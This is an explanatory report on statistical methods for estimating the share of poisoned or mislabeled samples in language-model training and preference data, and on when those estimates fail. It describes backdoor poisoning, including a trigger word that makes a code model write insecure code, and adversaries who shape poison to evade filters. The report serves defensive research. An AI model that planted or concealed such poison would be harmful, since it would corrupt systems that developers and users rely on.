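# Estimating the share of poisoned samples in AI training data, and when the estimates fail

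## Poisoned training data and the statistical models that describe it

An AI model learns its behaviour from training data, a large collection of examples. For a language model, these are mostly documents, many of them from the web. Later in training, they also include pairs of answers with a record of which one a person preferred. Developers gather examples from many sources and can inspect only a small part by hand, so some of the data is wrong. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what the model learns. Statisticians have methods for estimating what fraction of a dataset is bad without knowing for certain which examples are bad. The reliability of these estimates depends on where the bad examples came from, and estimation is hardest when an attacker wants them to go undetected.

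Training data can contain bad labels even without an attacker. A person comparing two chatbot answers may click carelessly or mix them up (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*). If the interface requires a choice, they have to pick one even when the answers seem equally good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that people are subjective and inconsistent, and that the same annotator may judge the same pair differently a month later. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this noise.

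A label flip is a corrupted sample whose input is genuine but whose label, or preferred answer, has changed. An email announcing a lottery win and labeled "not spam" is a label flip, whether a tired annotator or a spammer labeled it. A backdoor takes more planning. For example, an attacker might plant code samples in which a comment containing a made-up word always comes just before an insecure function. A model trained on them may write secure code in every ordinary test but insecure code whenever a prompt contains that word, which is called the trigger.

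Here, a poisoned sample is a training example that someone deliberately inserted or altered to change what the model learns. A corrupted sample is any training example that does not come from the intended clean process, whether by accident or on purpose. Statisticians call the presence of corrupted samples "contamination". Machine-learning researchers also use that word when test questions leak into the training data and inflate a model's scores, but this report uses only the statistical meaning.

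### Share and count

The share, written ε, is the fraction of training samples that are corrupted, and the count is their absolute number. Attacks with the same count can do similar damage even when their shares differ widely. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data compromised language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned share was therefore more than 20 times smaller for the largest models.

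This ought to lower expectations of any estimated share. In a corpus of ten million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0025%. A method accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, which would be very good by most standards, could not distinguish that corpus from a clean one. Shares are more informative about label errors, where each wrong label does a little harm and the harm adds up.

### Huber's mixture

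The standard model of contamination comes from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992). Huber wanted to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when some observations came from a different distribution, and he arrived at estimators intermediate between the mean and the median. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits the paper with the first general mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model and treats it as the founding work of robust statistics.

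In the Huber contamination model, the data are independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution, the process that generates uncorrupted samples, and Q is the corrupting distribution, the process that generates the corrupted ones. The model places no restriction on Q.

An equivalent way to write this gives every sample a hidden coin toss. For sample i, let Zᵢ equal 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If Zᵢ = 0, draw the sample Xᵢ from P; if Zᵢ = 1, draw it from Q. Averaging over the two outcomes recovers the mixture, since for any set A of possible samples

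Pr(Xᵢ ∈ A) = (1 − ε)·P(A) + ε·Q(A).

The latent indicator Zᵢ is an unobserved yes-or-no variable that records whether sample i is corrupted. Including Zᵢ in the model does not change the distribution of the data, but it makes the share of corrupted samples the average of a set of missing values. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models with missing values, can then be applied.

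Wang and Tan (2021), in *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models*, point out that the status of each observation is hidden and that samples from Q may fall anywhere. This makes the problem hard, because while some of these samples may be outliers in regions where clean data almost never fall, others may fall where clean data are common and cannot be identified individually.

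A corrupted sample can still be correct. If Q replaces an image's label with one picked at random from ten classes, one replacement in ten will be correct by chance, so a dataset with a corrupted share of 20% has wrong labels on only about 18% of its images. Anyone who compares an estimated share with a hand count of mistakes needs to know whether the estimate refers to corrupted samples or wrong labels.

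The probability ε is also distinct from the number of poisoned samples in a particular dataset. In *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) contaminate a clean dataset of n observations by replacing each one, independently and with probability ε, by a draw from Q. The number of replacements therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean nε and standard deviation √(nε(1 − ε)). They compare this with a scheme that replaces a fixed number of observations, nε rounded down, chosen uniformly at random.

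For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, Huber's model gives an expected count of 100 poisoned samples, with a standard deviation of about 10. Even someone who knew exactly which samples were poisoned could therefore estimate the underlying probability only to within roughly a tenth of its value. With a million samples, the uncertainty shrinks to about a hundredth. A developer with one dataset usually cares about the actual number of poisoned samples rather than the probability behind it. The binomial distribution is a fair description of careless annotators, but it is a convenient inaccuracy for most attacks, because an attacker who writes 250 documents has fixed the count rather than left it to chance. For large datasets, this difference matters little compared with the other ways an attacker can depart from the model.

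### What the corrupter may know and do

Robust statistics has several models of data corruption, which differ in how much power the adversary has. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines three of them.

Huber's model is the weakest, but it still lets the adversary choose the distribution Q of corrupted samples with full knowledge of the clean distribution P and of the algorithm that will process the data. Q can describe random label errors, where a sample from P has its label reversed, or a backdoor, where an input from P is given a trigger and the label that the attacker wants. "Huber contamination" is therefore not a synonym for random noise, and a method that assumes random label flips restricts Q more than the model does. The adversary cannot coordinate the corrupted samples, because each one is drawn from the same Q independently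 of every other sample in the dataset, clean or corrupted.

An oblivious adversary fixes the corruption before seeing which clean samples were drawn. In Canonne and colleagues' model, this adversary picks εn positions in the dataset and what to put there, and the remaining positions are then filled with random draws from P. The number of corrupted samples is now exactly εn and, more importantly, the corrupted samples can depend on each other. For example, an attacker can write a thousand poisoned documents as a set and make sure that no two look like near-duplicates, which independent draws from Q would not reliably achieve.

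An adaptive adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which εn points to change and how. It can therefore overwrite exactly those clean samples that would have contradicted the poison. An oblivious adversary overwrites clean samples blindly, which, as Canonne and colleagues note, amounts to merely adding bad ones. Under an adaptive adversary, the surviving clean samples are no longer an ordinary random draw from P, and the indicators are no longer independent coin tosses. The latent-indicator form then no longer correctly describes the data, however well it is fitted.

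Which model suits a real attack depends on the attacker's access to the data. Someone who posts web pages in the hope that a crawler will collect them cannot see the rest of the corpus and is roughly oblivious. Someone who downloads a public dataset, edits it and uploads the result under a similar name is fully adaptive. In *Lecture 15*, a set of MIT course notes, Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) take the adaptive model as the natural one for data poisoning because such an attacker can inspect the training set before injecting anything. Canonne and colleagues conclude that keeping the training data secret is a partial defence wherever the oblivious adversary is strictly weaker. Whether it is weaker depends on the statistical task.

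Terminology in the literature is not yet standardized. Hopkins and colleagues also call the adaptive model "Huber contamination", call Huber's own mixture the "additive mixture model", and reserve "oblivious" for an adversary who decides about each sample separately. Others call the adaptive model "strong contamination". This report uses the definitions given above throughout.

### Why anyone wants the number

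Estimating ε, the share of poisoned samples, helps a buyer of labelled data compare suppliers and a developer decide whether to clean a source or discard it. Many defences also require ε as an input.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a filter algorithm that estimates the mean of high-dimensional data when an adversary has corrupted some of the samples. It takes n samples and ε, the assumed share of corrupted samples, and assumes that clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. In each round, it computes the mean and covariance of the remaining samples. If no direction shows excess variance, it stops and returns the mean. Otherwise, it finds the direction of greatest variance and discards the samples that lie far out along it. The thresholds for discarding samples have to keep the total number removed in proportion to εn. A defence called spectral signatures applies the same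 idea to neural networks. It looks for unusual directions in a trained network's internal representations of its training examples, and flags the examples that lie far out along them.

A filter often needs only a cautious upper bound on the share of poisoned samples. Setting ε too high discards good data, which is harmful but seldom disastrous, whereas setting it too low leaves poison behind. Much of the theory likewise doesn't require a precise estimate of ε. Canonne and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given ε, and argue that this loses no generality because the algorithm can compute the largest share it could tolerate with the samples it has.

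Preference training is less forgiving. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For each pair it minimises a loss L = −log σ(m). Here m is a margin that measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. If annotators flipped some of the pairs, DPO learns from those in the wrong direction. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that each preference is flipped at random with the same probability ε, below one half, and replace the loss by

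[(1 − ε)·L(pair as reported) − ε·L(pair reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

Random flips mix some of the reversed loss into the ordinary loss. The subtraction removes it and the division restores the scale, so on average the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Training with the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. At ε = ½ the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

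All of this holds when ε is right. Let e be the rate that the developer plugs in and ε the true one. Repeating the calculation from their proof with two different rates gives an average corrected loss of

L(true order) + [(e − ε)/(1 − 2e)]·[L(true order) − L(reversed order)].

The extra term vanishes only when e = ε. If e is too low, some of the reversed loss remains, and the model learns preferences that are too weak. If e is too high, the reversed loss enters with a negative sign, and training rewards the model for exaggerating preferences.

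If careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time and the true flip rate is 10%, the reported labels favour A in 74% of cases. A model free to fit this one pair will settle on a preference for A of (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the assumed flip rate. That preference is 74% with e = 0, which is plain DPO, 80% with the correct e = 10%, 90% with e = 20%, and 100% with e = 26%. Beyond that point the loss has no finite minimum, and training pushes the margin up for as long as it runs. Overestimating the flip rate by ten percentage points therefore does more harm here than underestimating it by ten, and each further point of overestimation does more harm than the last because the denominator keeps shrinking.

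A stays ahead of its rival at all of these settings, but the strength of the preference suffers. Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same pattern. They fitted a linear preference model to data with randomly flipped labels and measured the distance between the fitted and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. With no flips, plain DPO had an error of 0.162, and the version corrected for a positive flip rate had an error of 0.445. With 10% of labels flipped, the errors were 0.364 for plain DPO and 0.219 for the corrected version. Correcting for flips that did not exist was therefore worse than ignoring a real flip rate of 10%. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the two methods estimated the direction of the parameters equally accurately and differed only in scale.

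Knowing the true rate of flipped labels may also not be enough to fully restore a model's quality. Luo and colleagues flipped a known fraction of the labels in 19,852 preference pairs, then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on them, using a corrected loss that was given the true rate. They compared the model's answers with those of a model trained on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means parity. With 10% of the labels flipped, the corrected loss produced a win rate of 49.4%, against 45.9% for plain DPO. With 30% flipped, the rates were 40.0% and 34.5%. The correction recovered part of the lost quality, but it applies a single global rate to every pair and so cannot repair the particular pairs that are wrong.

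In practice, the developer does not know ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theorems and tune it by validation in their experiments. They tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue from the AI company Anthropic, where the true flip rate is unknown, and kept 10% because it predicted held-out preferences best. This is a sensible way to choose a setting but a poor way to measure the flip rate, because they tried only four values, none of them zero, and the held-out labels came from the same dataset and presumably had the same kind of errors. Luo and colleagues could tune their simulated methods on labels they knew to be clean. A developer without such labels has to estimate ε from the corrupted data itself.

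## How EM turns doubts about single samples into an estimated share

A developer who knows roughly what clean samples look like can estimate the probability that each sample is corrupted. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm averages these probabilities to estimate the corrupted share. It then uses this estimate to revise the probabilities, because an odd-looking sample is more likely to be corrupted when corruption is common. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the method and gave its general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, noting that other statisticians had already proposed it many times for specific problems.

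### The two steps

If the indicators Zᵢ were visible, estimating the share would only require counting the ones. Since they are hidden, the developer has to work with Huber's mixture. If p and q are the densities of P and Q, the log-likelihood of n independent samples is

ℓ = Σᵢ log[(1 − ε)·p(xᵢ) + ε·q(xᵢ)].

The best-fitting values of ε and any unknown parameters in p and q are those that maximize ℓ. Finding them directly is awkward because the sum inside the logarithm makes the best value of each unknown depend on the others. EM avoids this by alternating between two easier problems.

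The E-step (for "expectation") holds the current parameters fixed and applies Bayes' rule to each sample. The posterior probability that sample i is corrupted is

γᵢ = ε·q(xᵢ) / [(1 − ε)·p(xᵢ) + ε·q(xᵢ)].

The M-step (for "maximization") treats sample i as a fraction γᵢ of a corrupted sample and a fraction 1 − γᵢ of a clean one. It chooses new parameters to maximise

Σᵢ [γᵢ log ε + (1 − γᵢ) log(1 − ε)] + Σᵢ (1 − γᵢ) log p(xᵢ) + Σᵢ γᵢ log q(xᵢ).

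Only the first sum contains ε. Setting its derivative to zero gives Σγᵢ/ε = Σ(1 − γᵢ)/(1 − ε), and therefore

new ε = (1/n)·Σᵢ γᵢ.

The new share is the average posterior probability that a sample is poisoned. The second sum is an ordinary fit of the clean model, except that samples that are more likely to be poisoned get less weight. The third is the same kind of fit for Q, except that those samples get more weight. The algorithm then returns to the E-step with the new values and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

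The likelihood never falls along the way. Because the logarithm is a concave function, any number γ between 0 and 1 satisfies

log[(1 − ε)p + εq] ≥ (1 − γ)·log[(1 − ε)p/(1 − γ)] + γ·log[εq/γ],

with equality exactly when γ is the posterior. Summed over the samples, the right-hand side is a lower bound on ℓ. The E-step makes the bound touch ℓ at the current parameters. The M-step moves the parameters to where the bound is highest, and since ℓ lies on or above the bound everywhere, ℓ must rise at least as much as the bound did.

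Dempster and colleagues proved this for a much wider class of models, and also for a "generalized" EM whose M-step improves the bound without maximising it. That extension covers neural networks, which are rarely trained all the way to an optimum. It does not cover updates computed on a small batch of samples, because these can raise the bound for that batch and lower it for the rest of the data.

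The derivative of ℓ with respect to ε is (Σγᵢ − nε)/[ε(1 − ε)], so wherever the algorithm converges between 0 and 1, the average posterior equals the estimated share. This is true however badly p and q describe the data, so it is no evidence that the estimate is right.

### Ten scores by hand

Suppose a developer gives each sample a suspicion score, such as a trained model's standardised loss on it. Clean samples have scores that follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and corrupted samples have scores that follow N(3,1). The first guess at the corrupted share is ε = 0.1.

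A sample with a score of 2 has density 0.054 under P and 0.242 under Q. Its posterior is

0.1 × 0.242 / (0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 0.242) = 0.0242/0.0728 ≈ 0.33.

The score is about four and a half times as likely under Q as under P, but clean samples are nine times as common under the first guess, so the sample is still probably clean. The remaining posteriors can be computed from the density ratio q/p, which for these two distributions is exp(3x − 4.5) at a score x. The table covers two iterations for ten scores.

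| Score | Density ratio q/p | Posterior with ε = 0.100 | Posterior with ε = 0.128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −1.0 | 0.0006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.2 | 0.0061 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 0.223 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 2.0 | 4.48 | 0.332 | 0.396 |
| 3.0 | 90.0 | 0.909 | 0.929 |
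| Sum | | 1.277 | 1.371 |

The first E-step produces posteriors that add up to 1.277, so the first M-step sets ε to 0.128. This higher share raises every posterior a little, so the second sum is 1.371 and the second M-step sets ε to 0.137. With further rounds, ε settles at about 0.141. The log-likelihood, measured relative to a model with no corruption, rises from 1.784 at the start to 1.836 and then 1.841.

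Here P and Q stayed fixed. If their means were unknown, the M-step would also re-estimate them as averages of the scores, weighted by the posteriors. The plain average of the ten scores is 0.36. After the first E-step, the weighted average is 0.02 for the clean distribution and 2.68 for the corrupting one, so the two high scores barely affect the clean mean.

Only one of the ten samples has a posterior above one half, yet the estimated number of corrupted samples is 1.4. Averaging posteriors and counting flagged samples can give different shares in large datasets too. If 10% of samples came from N(3,1) and the developer flagged every posterior above one half, the cut-off would be a score of 2.23, and about 8.9% of the dataset would lie above it. This flagged set would miss 22% of the corrupted samples, and 13% of its members would be clean. The average posterior would still be 10%, because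 it includes the small posteriors of unflagged samples.

EM converges faster when the scores separate the two groups better. Near the end, each iteration multiplies the remaining error in ε by the average of γᵢ(1 − γᵢ) divided by ε(1 − ε), which is about 0.29 in this example. Dempster and colleagues illustrate EM with a genetic model of 197 animals, where each iteration left about 13% of the previous error. If P and Q overlap so much that every posterior is close to ε, the factor is close to 1 and each iteration barely changes the estimate. A program that stops when the changes become small will then return a value near its starting guess.

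### What to assume about Q

Huber's model puts no restriction on Q, but the E-step requires a value for q(xᵢ). So the developer has to supply some description of corrupted data, and the estimated share refers to corruption that fits that description.

A uniform density assumes the least about corrupted samples. It treats them as equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width Δ, so q = 1/Δ. In *Modelling and detecting mild and gross anomalies in circular data*, Punzo, Bekker and colleagues (2026) use a uniform density for compass directions such as wind measurements, where the range is the full circle. They interpret the fitted weight of the uniform part as the proportion of "gross" anomalies.

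For data without natural limits, the range is harder to choose. Novi Inverardi and Taufer (2020), in *Outlier detection through mixtures with an improper component*, replace q with a constant c over the whole line. This constant is not a probability density, because the area under it is infinite. Maximum likelihood cannot be used to choose c, because raising c always improves the fit. Instead, they fix the share and solve for the c at which the average posterior equals that share. Since this equation is used to find c, it cannot also estimate the share, which must be known or estimated another way.

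Their rule of thumb is to try many values for the clean proportion and take the smallest one at which c drops almost to zero. On 35 draws from N(0,1) plus five outliers, most of them far away, it gave a clean proportion of 0.88, close to the true value of 0.875. They also applied it to 344 commercial samples of concentrated grape must, some of which contained added sugar from other plants. The rule put the adulterated share at 24%, in line with an earlier analysis that had identified 83 such samples. This is an encouraging result on deliberate corruption, but the chemistry made the share easier to estimate. The isotope ratios used in the test depend on the plant that made the sugar, and an adulterator has much less control over them than a poisoner has over the wording of a document.

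A parametric family, such as N(3,1) with an adjustable mean, makes Q more specific. For "mild" anomalies, Punzo and colleagues use a wider copy of the clean distribution, centred on the same direction, and they also fit both kinds of anomaly together in a three-part mixture. A wider copy suits noisy measurements but describes most poisoning poorly, because poisoned samples tend to form a tight cluster to one side of the clean data. If the wider copy narrows until it matches the original, P and Q become the same distribution, and every share fits the data equally well.

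Neural networks can learn Q from the corrupted data itself. In Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, the data are inputs x with labels y, and one shared network has three outputs. These are a clean prediction p(y|x), a distribution q(y|x) of corrupted labels, and a probability π(x) that an input of this kind has a corrupted label. Training minimises

−log[(1 − π(x))·p(y|x) + π(x)·q(y|x)]

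averaged over the dataset. This is the same marginal likelihood with a share that varies from input to input, and averaging the resulting posteriors gives an overall share. There is no separate E-step, but the posterior is still at work: the gradient for the clean prediction equals its ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 − γᵢ.

### The cost of flagging everything

A normalised Q makes the model less likely to attribute every hard-to-fit sample to corruption. Q's density has to add up to 1 over all possible samples, so a Q broad enough to account for anything gives each particular sample little probability. With a uniform Q, assigning a sample to corruption contributes −log Δ to the log-likelihood. Leeney and colleagues call this the Occam penalty and point out that it has no strength parameter to tune.

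Suppose clean scores come from P = N(0,1) and Q is uniform between −10 and 10, so that Δ = 20. Treating the entire dataset as corrupted gives every clean sample a log-density of −log 20, or about −3.00, while the average under P is about −1.42. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.58 per sample, so with a thousand clean samples the likelihood is higher under P by a factor of roughly e¹⁵⁷⁷.

The same penalty also sets the bar for individual samples. A sample is more likely corrupted than clean when

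log p(x) + log Δ < log[ε/(1 − ε)].

With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 20, this happens at scores beyond about ±2.9. If the developer widens the range a hundredfold, to Δ = 2,000, the cut-off moves to ±4.2. Punzo and colleagues present classification by posterior as a way to avoid subjective thresholds. The developer no longer chooses a threshold directly, but the cut-off still depends partly on the width of Q, which is also a matter of judgement when the scale is unbounded.

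The penalty is weaker when Q is flexible. Normalisation prevents q from exceeding p everywhere, but q can still equal p everywhere. If Q learns to copy the clean prediction, EM can assign any number of samples to it without lowering the likelihood, which is then the same for a share of 1% as for a share of 99%.

### One reliability for each source

Using a single ε treats all suppliers of data alike. But developers often know who supplied each label, which may help them spot a careless or hostile source. The method for this comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

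In the model, each source has its own table of error rates, which gives the probability that the source reports class s when the true class is k. The hidden variable is the true class of each item. The E-step combines the reports on an item into a posterior over its true class, giving more weight to sources with low error rates. The M-step re-estimates each table by counting the source's reports, using the posteriors in place of the unknown true classes.

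Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time label an email as spam, a third who is right 90% of the time labels it as legitimate, and both classes are equally common. The odds in favour of spam are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.25, a probability of 20%, so the more accurate annotator's label outweighs the other two.

All of this depends on several sources labelling the same item. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) explain why the standard algorithm fails when each item has only one label. The algorithm starts by taking the majority vote as the truth, but the majority of one vote is just that annotator's label, so every annotator looks perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a classifier on all the labels and use its predictions as the estimated truth. An annotator who picks labels at random will then disagree with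 the classifier much more often than a careful one. This method fails if the classifier memorises the wrong labels, because every annotator then looks perfect again.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, bring the same idea to preference training, with the language model itself in the role of the classifier. Annotator k has a reliability ηₖ, the probability that a label from this annotator matches the preference that would have been reported without error. Let aᵢ be the probability that the current model gives to the reported order of pair i. Under DPO, this is σ(m), the logistic function of the margin. The reported order can arise as a correct report of that preference or as a flipped report of the opposite one, so its probability is

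aᵢ·ηₖ + (1 − aᵢ)·(1 − ηₖ).

This is the mixture from before, with 1 − ηₖ as the share for source k and the reversed preference as Q. Because the corrupting distribution is the clean one turned round, it needs no parameters of its own. Bayes' rule gives the posterior that the label is correct:

wᵢ = aᵢ·ηₖ / [aᵢ·ηₖ + (1 − aᵢ)·(1 − ηₖ)].

The M-step trains the language model to minimise

−Σᵢ [wᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ)],

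so that a label with a low wᵢ pushes the model towards the opposite order. It then updates each annotator's reliability to the average wᵢ over the Nₖ labels that the annotator supplied:

new ηₖ = (1/Nₖ)·Σ wᵢ.

The derivation is the same as for ε, but applied to each annotator's labels separately. Averaging 1 − ηₖ over annotators, weighted by how many labels each supplied, gives the overall share of flipped labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues update ηₖ after each small batch, moving it part of the way towards that batch's average. If a dataset does not record who labelled what, they treat all the labels as coming from one annotator.

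Suppose an annotator's current reliability estimate is 0.9. If the model gives the reported order a probability of 0.9, the posterior probability that the label is correct is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If the model gives it 0.1, the posterior falls to 0.5. If the model gives it 0.5, the posterior is 0.9, the same as the current reliability estimate, so pairs like this provide no information about the annotator. A single label isn't enough to measure an annotator's reliability either, because the likelihood is a straight line in ηₖ and reaches its maximum at a reliability of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

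Cao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, repeated updates converge to the true reliability from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. The log-likelihood then has a single peak in ηₖ, so the updates cannot converge to any other value. In real training, however, the model learns its preferences from the same labels it is used to judge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels and fail to remove the noise.

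### How the estimate fails without an adversary

No EM step lowers the log-likelihood. With P and Q fixed, the log-likelihood has a single peak in ε, and EM converges to it from any starting share strictly between 0 and 1. If EM also has to fit P or Q, there may be several peaks, and which one it reaches depends on the starting values.

Suppose 85% of the scores are clean and follow N(0,1), 5% are corrupted and cluster around 8, and 10% are corrupted and cluster around −8. The developer fits a single corrupting distribution Q, N(μ,1), and estimates μ from the data. If μ starts near 8, Q converges to that cluster and EM estimates a share of 5%. The samples near −8 are very improbable under P but far more improbable under Q, so their posterior probabilities of corruption are almost zero. If μ starts near −8, EM estimates 10%. Running EM from many starting points and keeping the fit with the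 highest likelihood selects the 10% estimate, which is closer to the true share of 15% but still too low.

Starting reliabilities also matter in preference training. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, starting at 0.9 produced a noticeably better language model than starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

A second problem is that the highest likelihood may be infinite. If Q is a normal distribution with both its mean and its variance free, the mean can sit exactly on one sample while the variance shrinks towards zero. The density at that sample then grows without limit while P still accounts for the other samples, so ℓ goes to infinity. The estimated share at this "best" fit is 1/n, or 0.01% in a dataset of ten thousand, which depends only on the size of the dataset. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum variance. Models of labels, such as those of Leeney and colleagues, avoid the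 problem because the probability of a label cannot exceed 1.

If P and Q belong to the same family of distributions, swapping them and replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine which component is clean. For this reason, *Handling mild outliers and unobserved values in compositional datasets using finite mixtures* (2026) requires the outlier share within each cluster to be below one half before treating a high posterior as the sign of an outlier. This restriction assumes that most data are clean. If 60% of a source's samples were corrupted, a method with this restriction could estimate the corrupted share at 40% and flag the clean samples.

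Preference training has the same symmetry. Reversing every preference in the model and replacing each annotator's reliability ηₖ with 1 − ηₖ does not change the probability of the observed labels. Cao and colleagues start every reliability between 0.5 and 1, which steers training towards the solution in which annotators are usually right.

Misfit is harder to cure than any of these, because neither better optimisation nor more data removes it. Suppose a dataset contains no poison at all, but 3% of its clean samples are rare and legitimate: an unusual programming style, say, or a dialect that few documents use. Suppose too that their suspicion scores happen to follow N(3,1). The true clean distribution is then

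0.97·N(0,1) + 0.03·N(3,1).

The developer, who has overlooked the rare group, fits

(1 − ε)·N(0,1) + ε·N(3,1).

At ε = 0.03 the two expressions are identical, and no other value of ε fits as well. Writing f for the density of the data, the average posterior at this value is

∫ [0.03·q(x)/f(x)]·f(x) dx = 0.03·∫ q(x) dx = 0.03.

The method estimates 3% poison when there is none. With a million samples, the standard error would be about 0.02 percentage points, so the false estimate would look precise and stable to the developer. If an attacker then added poison that also looked like Q, the estimate would be the sum of the false share and the real one.

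If the clean distribution has longer tails than the developer assumed, a wider second component can absorb the tails and take a positive share, even though the data contain no separate group. Punzo and colleagues say that the observations they class as mild anomalies typically reflect limitations of the model. In preference data, an annotator with sincere but uncommon tastes will disagree with the language model about as often as a careless one, so both will receive similarly low reliability estimates.

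The estimate can instead be too low if P is too flexible. A large enough network can learn the corrupted labels as though they were part of the task, which makes them look clean. Leeney and colleagues saw signs of this with images of trucks, where their clean prediction evidently fit labels that had been flipped to "automobile".

A wrongly specified Q can also hide corruption, because the posterior depends on how well the two components explain a score relative to each other, not on whether either explains it well. With N(0,1) for clean scores and N(3,1) for corrupted ones, a score of −10 is extremely unlikely under both. But it is nearer to 0 than to 3, so its posterior probability of corruption is below one in a quadrillion, and if EM also estimates the clean mean, the sample will pull that estimate down. Wang and Tan note that maximum likelihood is known not to be robust under Huber's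 model. Adding a component for corruption protects the fit only against corruption that the component can describe.

A sample of known clean data would show that the 3% is spurious, because the same rare group would appear there too. Even then, the developer can recover the share only if Q is irreducible, meaning that no part of Q is a copy of P.

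## Theory: when the data determine the share

A quantity is identifiable if knowing the exact distribution of the observed data would be enough to determine it. The share of corrupted samples in Huber's model is not identifiable. The model lets corrupted samples follow any distribution Q, so counting some clean samples as corrupted gives a larger share that fits the data equally well.

Let F be the distribution of the observed data, F = (1 − ε)P + εQ. Choose any δ between 0 and 1 − ε and move that much of P into the corrupting distribution:

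F = (1 − ε − δ)P + (ε + δ)Q′, with Q′ = (εQ + δP)/(ε + δ).

Multiplying out the second term gives εQ + δP, and the δP replaces the amount subtracted from the first term. Q′ is a weighted average of two probability distributions, so it is also a probability distribution and the model allows it. A share of ε + δ therefore fits the data exactly as well as a share of ε, and at δ = 1 − ε the whole dataset counts as corrupted. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) gives the same alternative decomposition in terms of the clean proportion. P is the same in both versions, so even knowing P exactly would not determine which share is right. EM gave a single answer in the earlier examples only because the developer had specified what Q looks like.

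### The smallest share that fits

A clean reference sample, meaning samples that the developer knows come from P, at least rules out values of the poisoned share that are too low. Suppose clean data are 50% news, 30% code and 20% forum posts, while the training set is 45% news, 27% code and 28% forum posts. If 95% of the training set were clean, clean news alone would make up 47.5% of it, more than the 45% observed. At most 90% of the training set can be clean, and at least 10% must be poisoned, because news and code are each only 90% as common in it as in clean data.

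Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, put this idea in general form. The maximal clean proportion κ(F|P) is the largest α for which F = αP + (1 − α)G for some distribution G. If f and p are the densities of F and P, it equals

κ(F|P) = inf f(x)/p(x),

where the infimum is the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches wherever p is positive. To see why, note that if F contains a proportion α of P, then f is at least αp everywhere, so α cannot exceed the ratio anywhere. Conversely, if α is the infimum, f − αp is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a valid density for G.

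For Huber's mixture the ratio f/p is (1 − ε) + ε·q/p. Its infimum is therefore (1 − ε) + ε·κ(Q|P), which rearranges to

1 − κ(F|P) = ε·[1 − κ(Q|P)].

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) uses this identity to calculate the error of estimators that assume irreducibility. The left side depends only on the observed data and the reference sample, and it never exceeds the true share. If there is any corruption, the left side equals the true share exactly when κ(Q|P) = 0, which is the definition of an irreducible Q.

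Irreducibility requires some kind of clean sample that almost never occurs among the corrupted samples, which can otherwise look ordinary. For example, if every poisoned document contains a made-up trigger word, all documents without the word are clean. Their frequency in the training data divided by their frequency in the reference sample is exactly 1 − ε.

In the running example, clean scores come from N(0,1) and corrupted ones from N(3,1). The ratio q/p approaches zero for very low scores, so Q is irreducible. Sanderson and Scott note that this holds for any two normal distributions with different means, as long as P is at least as spread out as Q. If Q is wider, it is not irreducible, because q/p then has a minimum above zero. The table gives the minimum share for several choices of Q when the true share is 10%.

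| Scores of corrupted samples | Lowest value of q/p | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 0 | 10.0% |
| N(3,2) | 0.11 | 8.9% |
| N(0,2) | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Half from N(0,1), half from N(3,1) | 0.50 | 5.0% |
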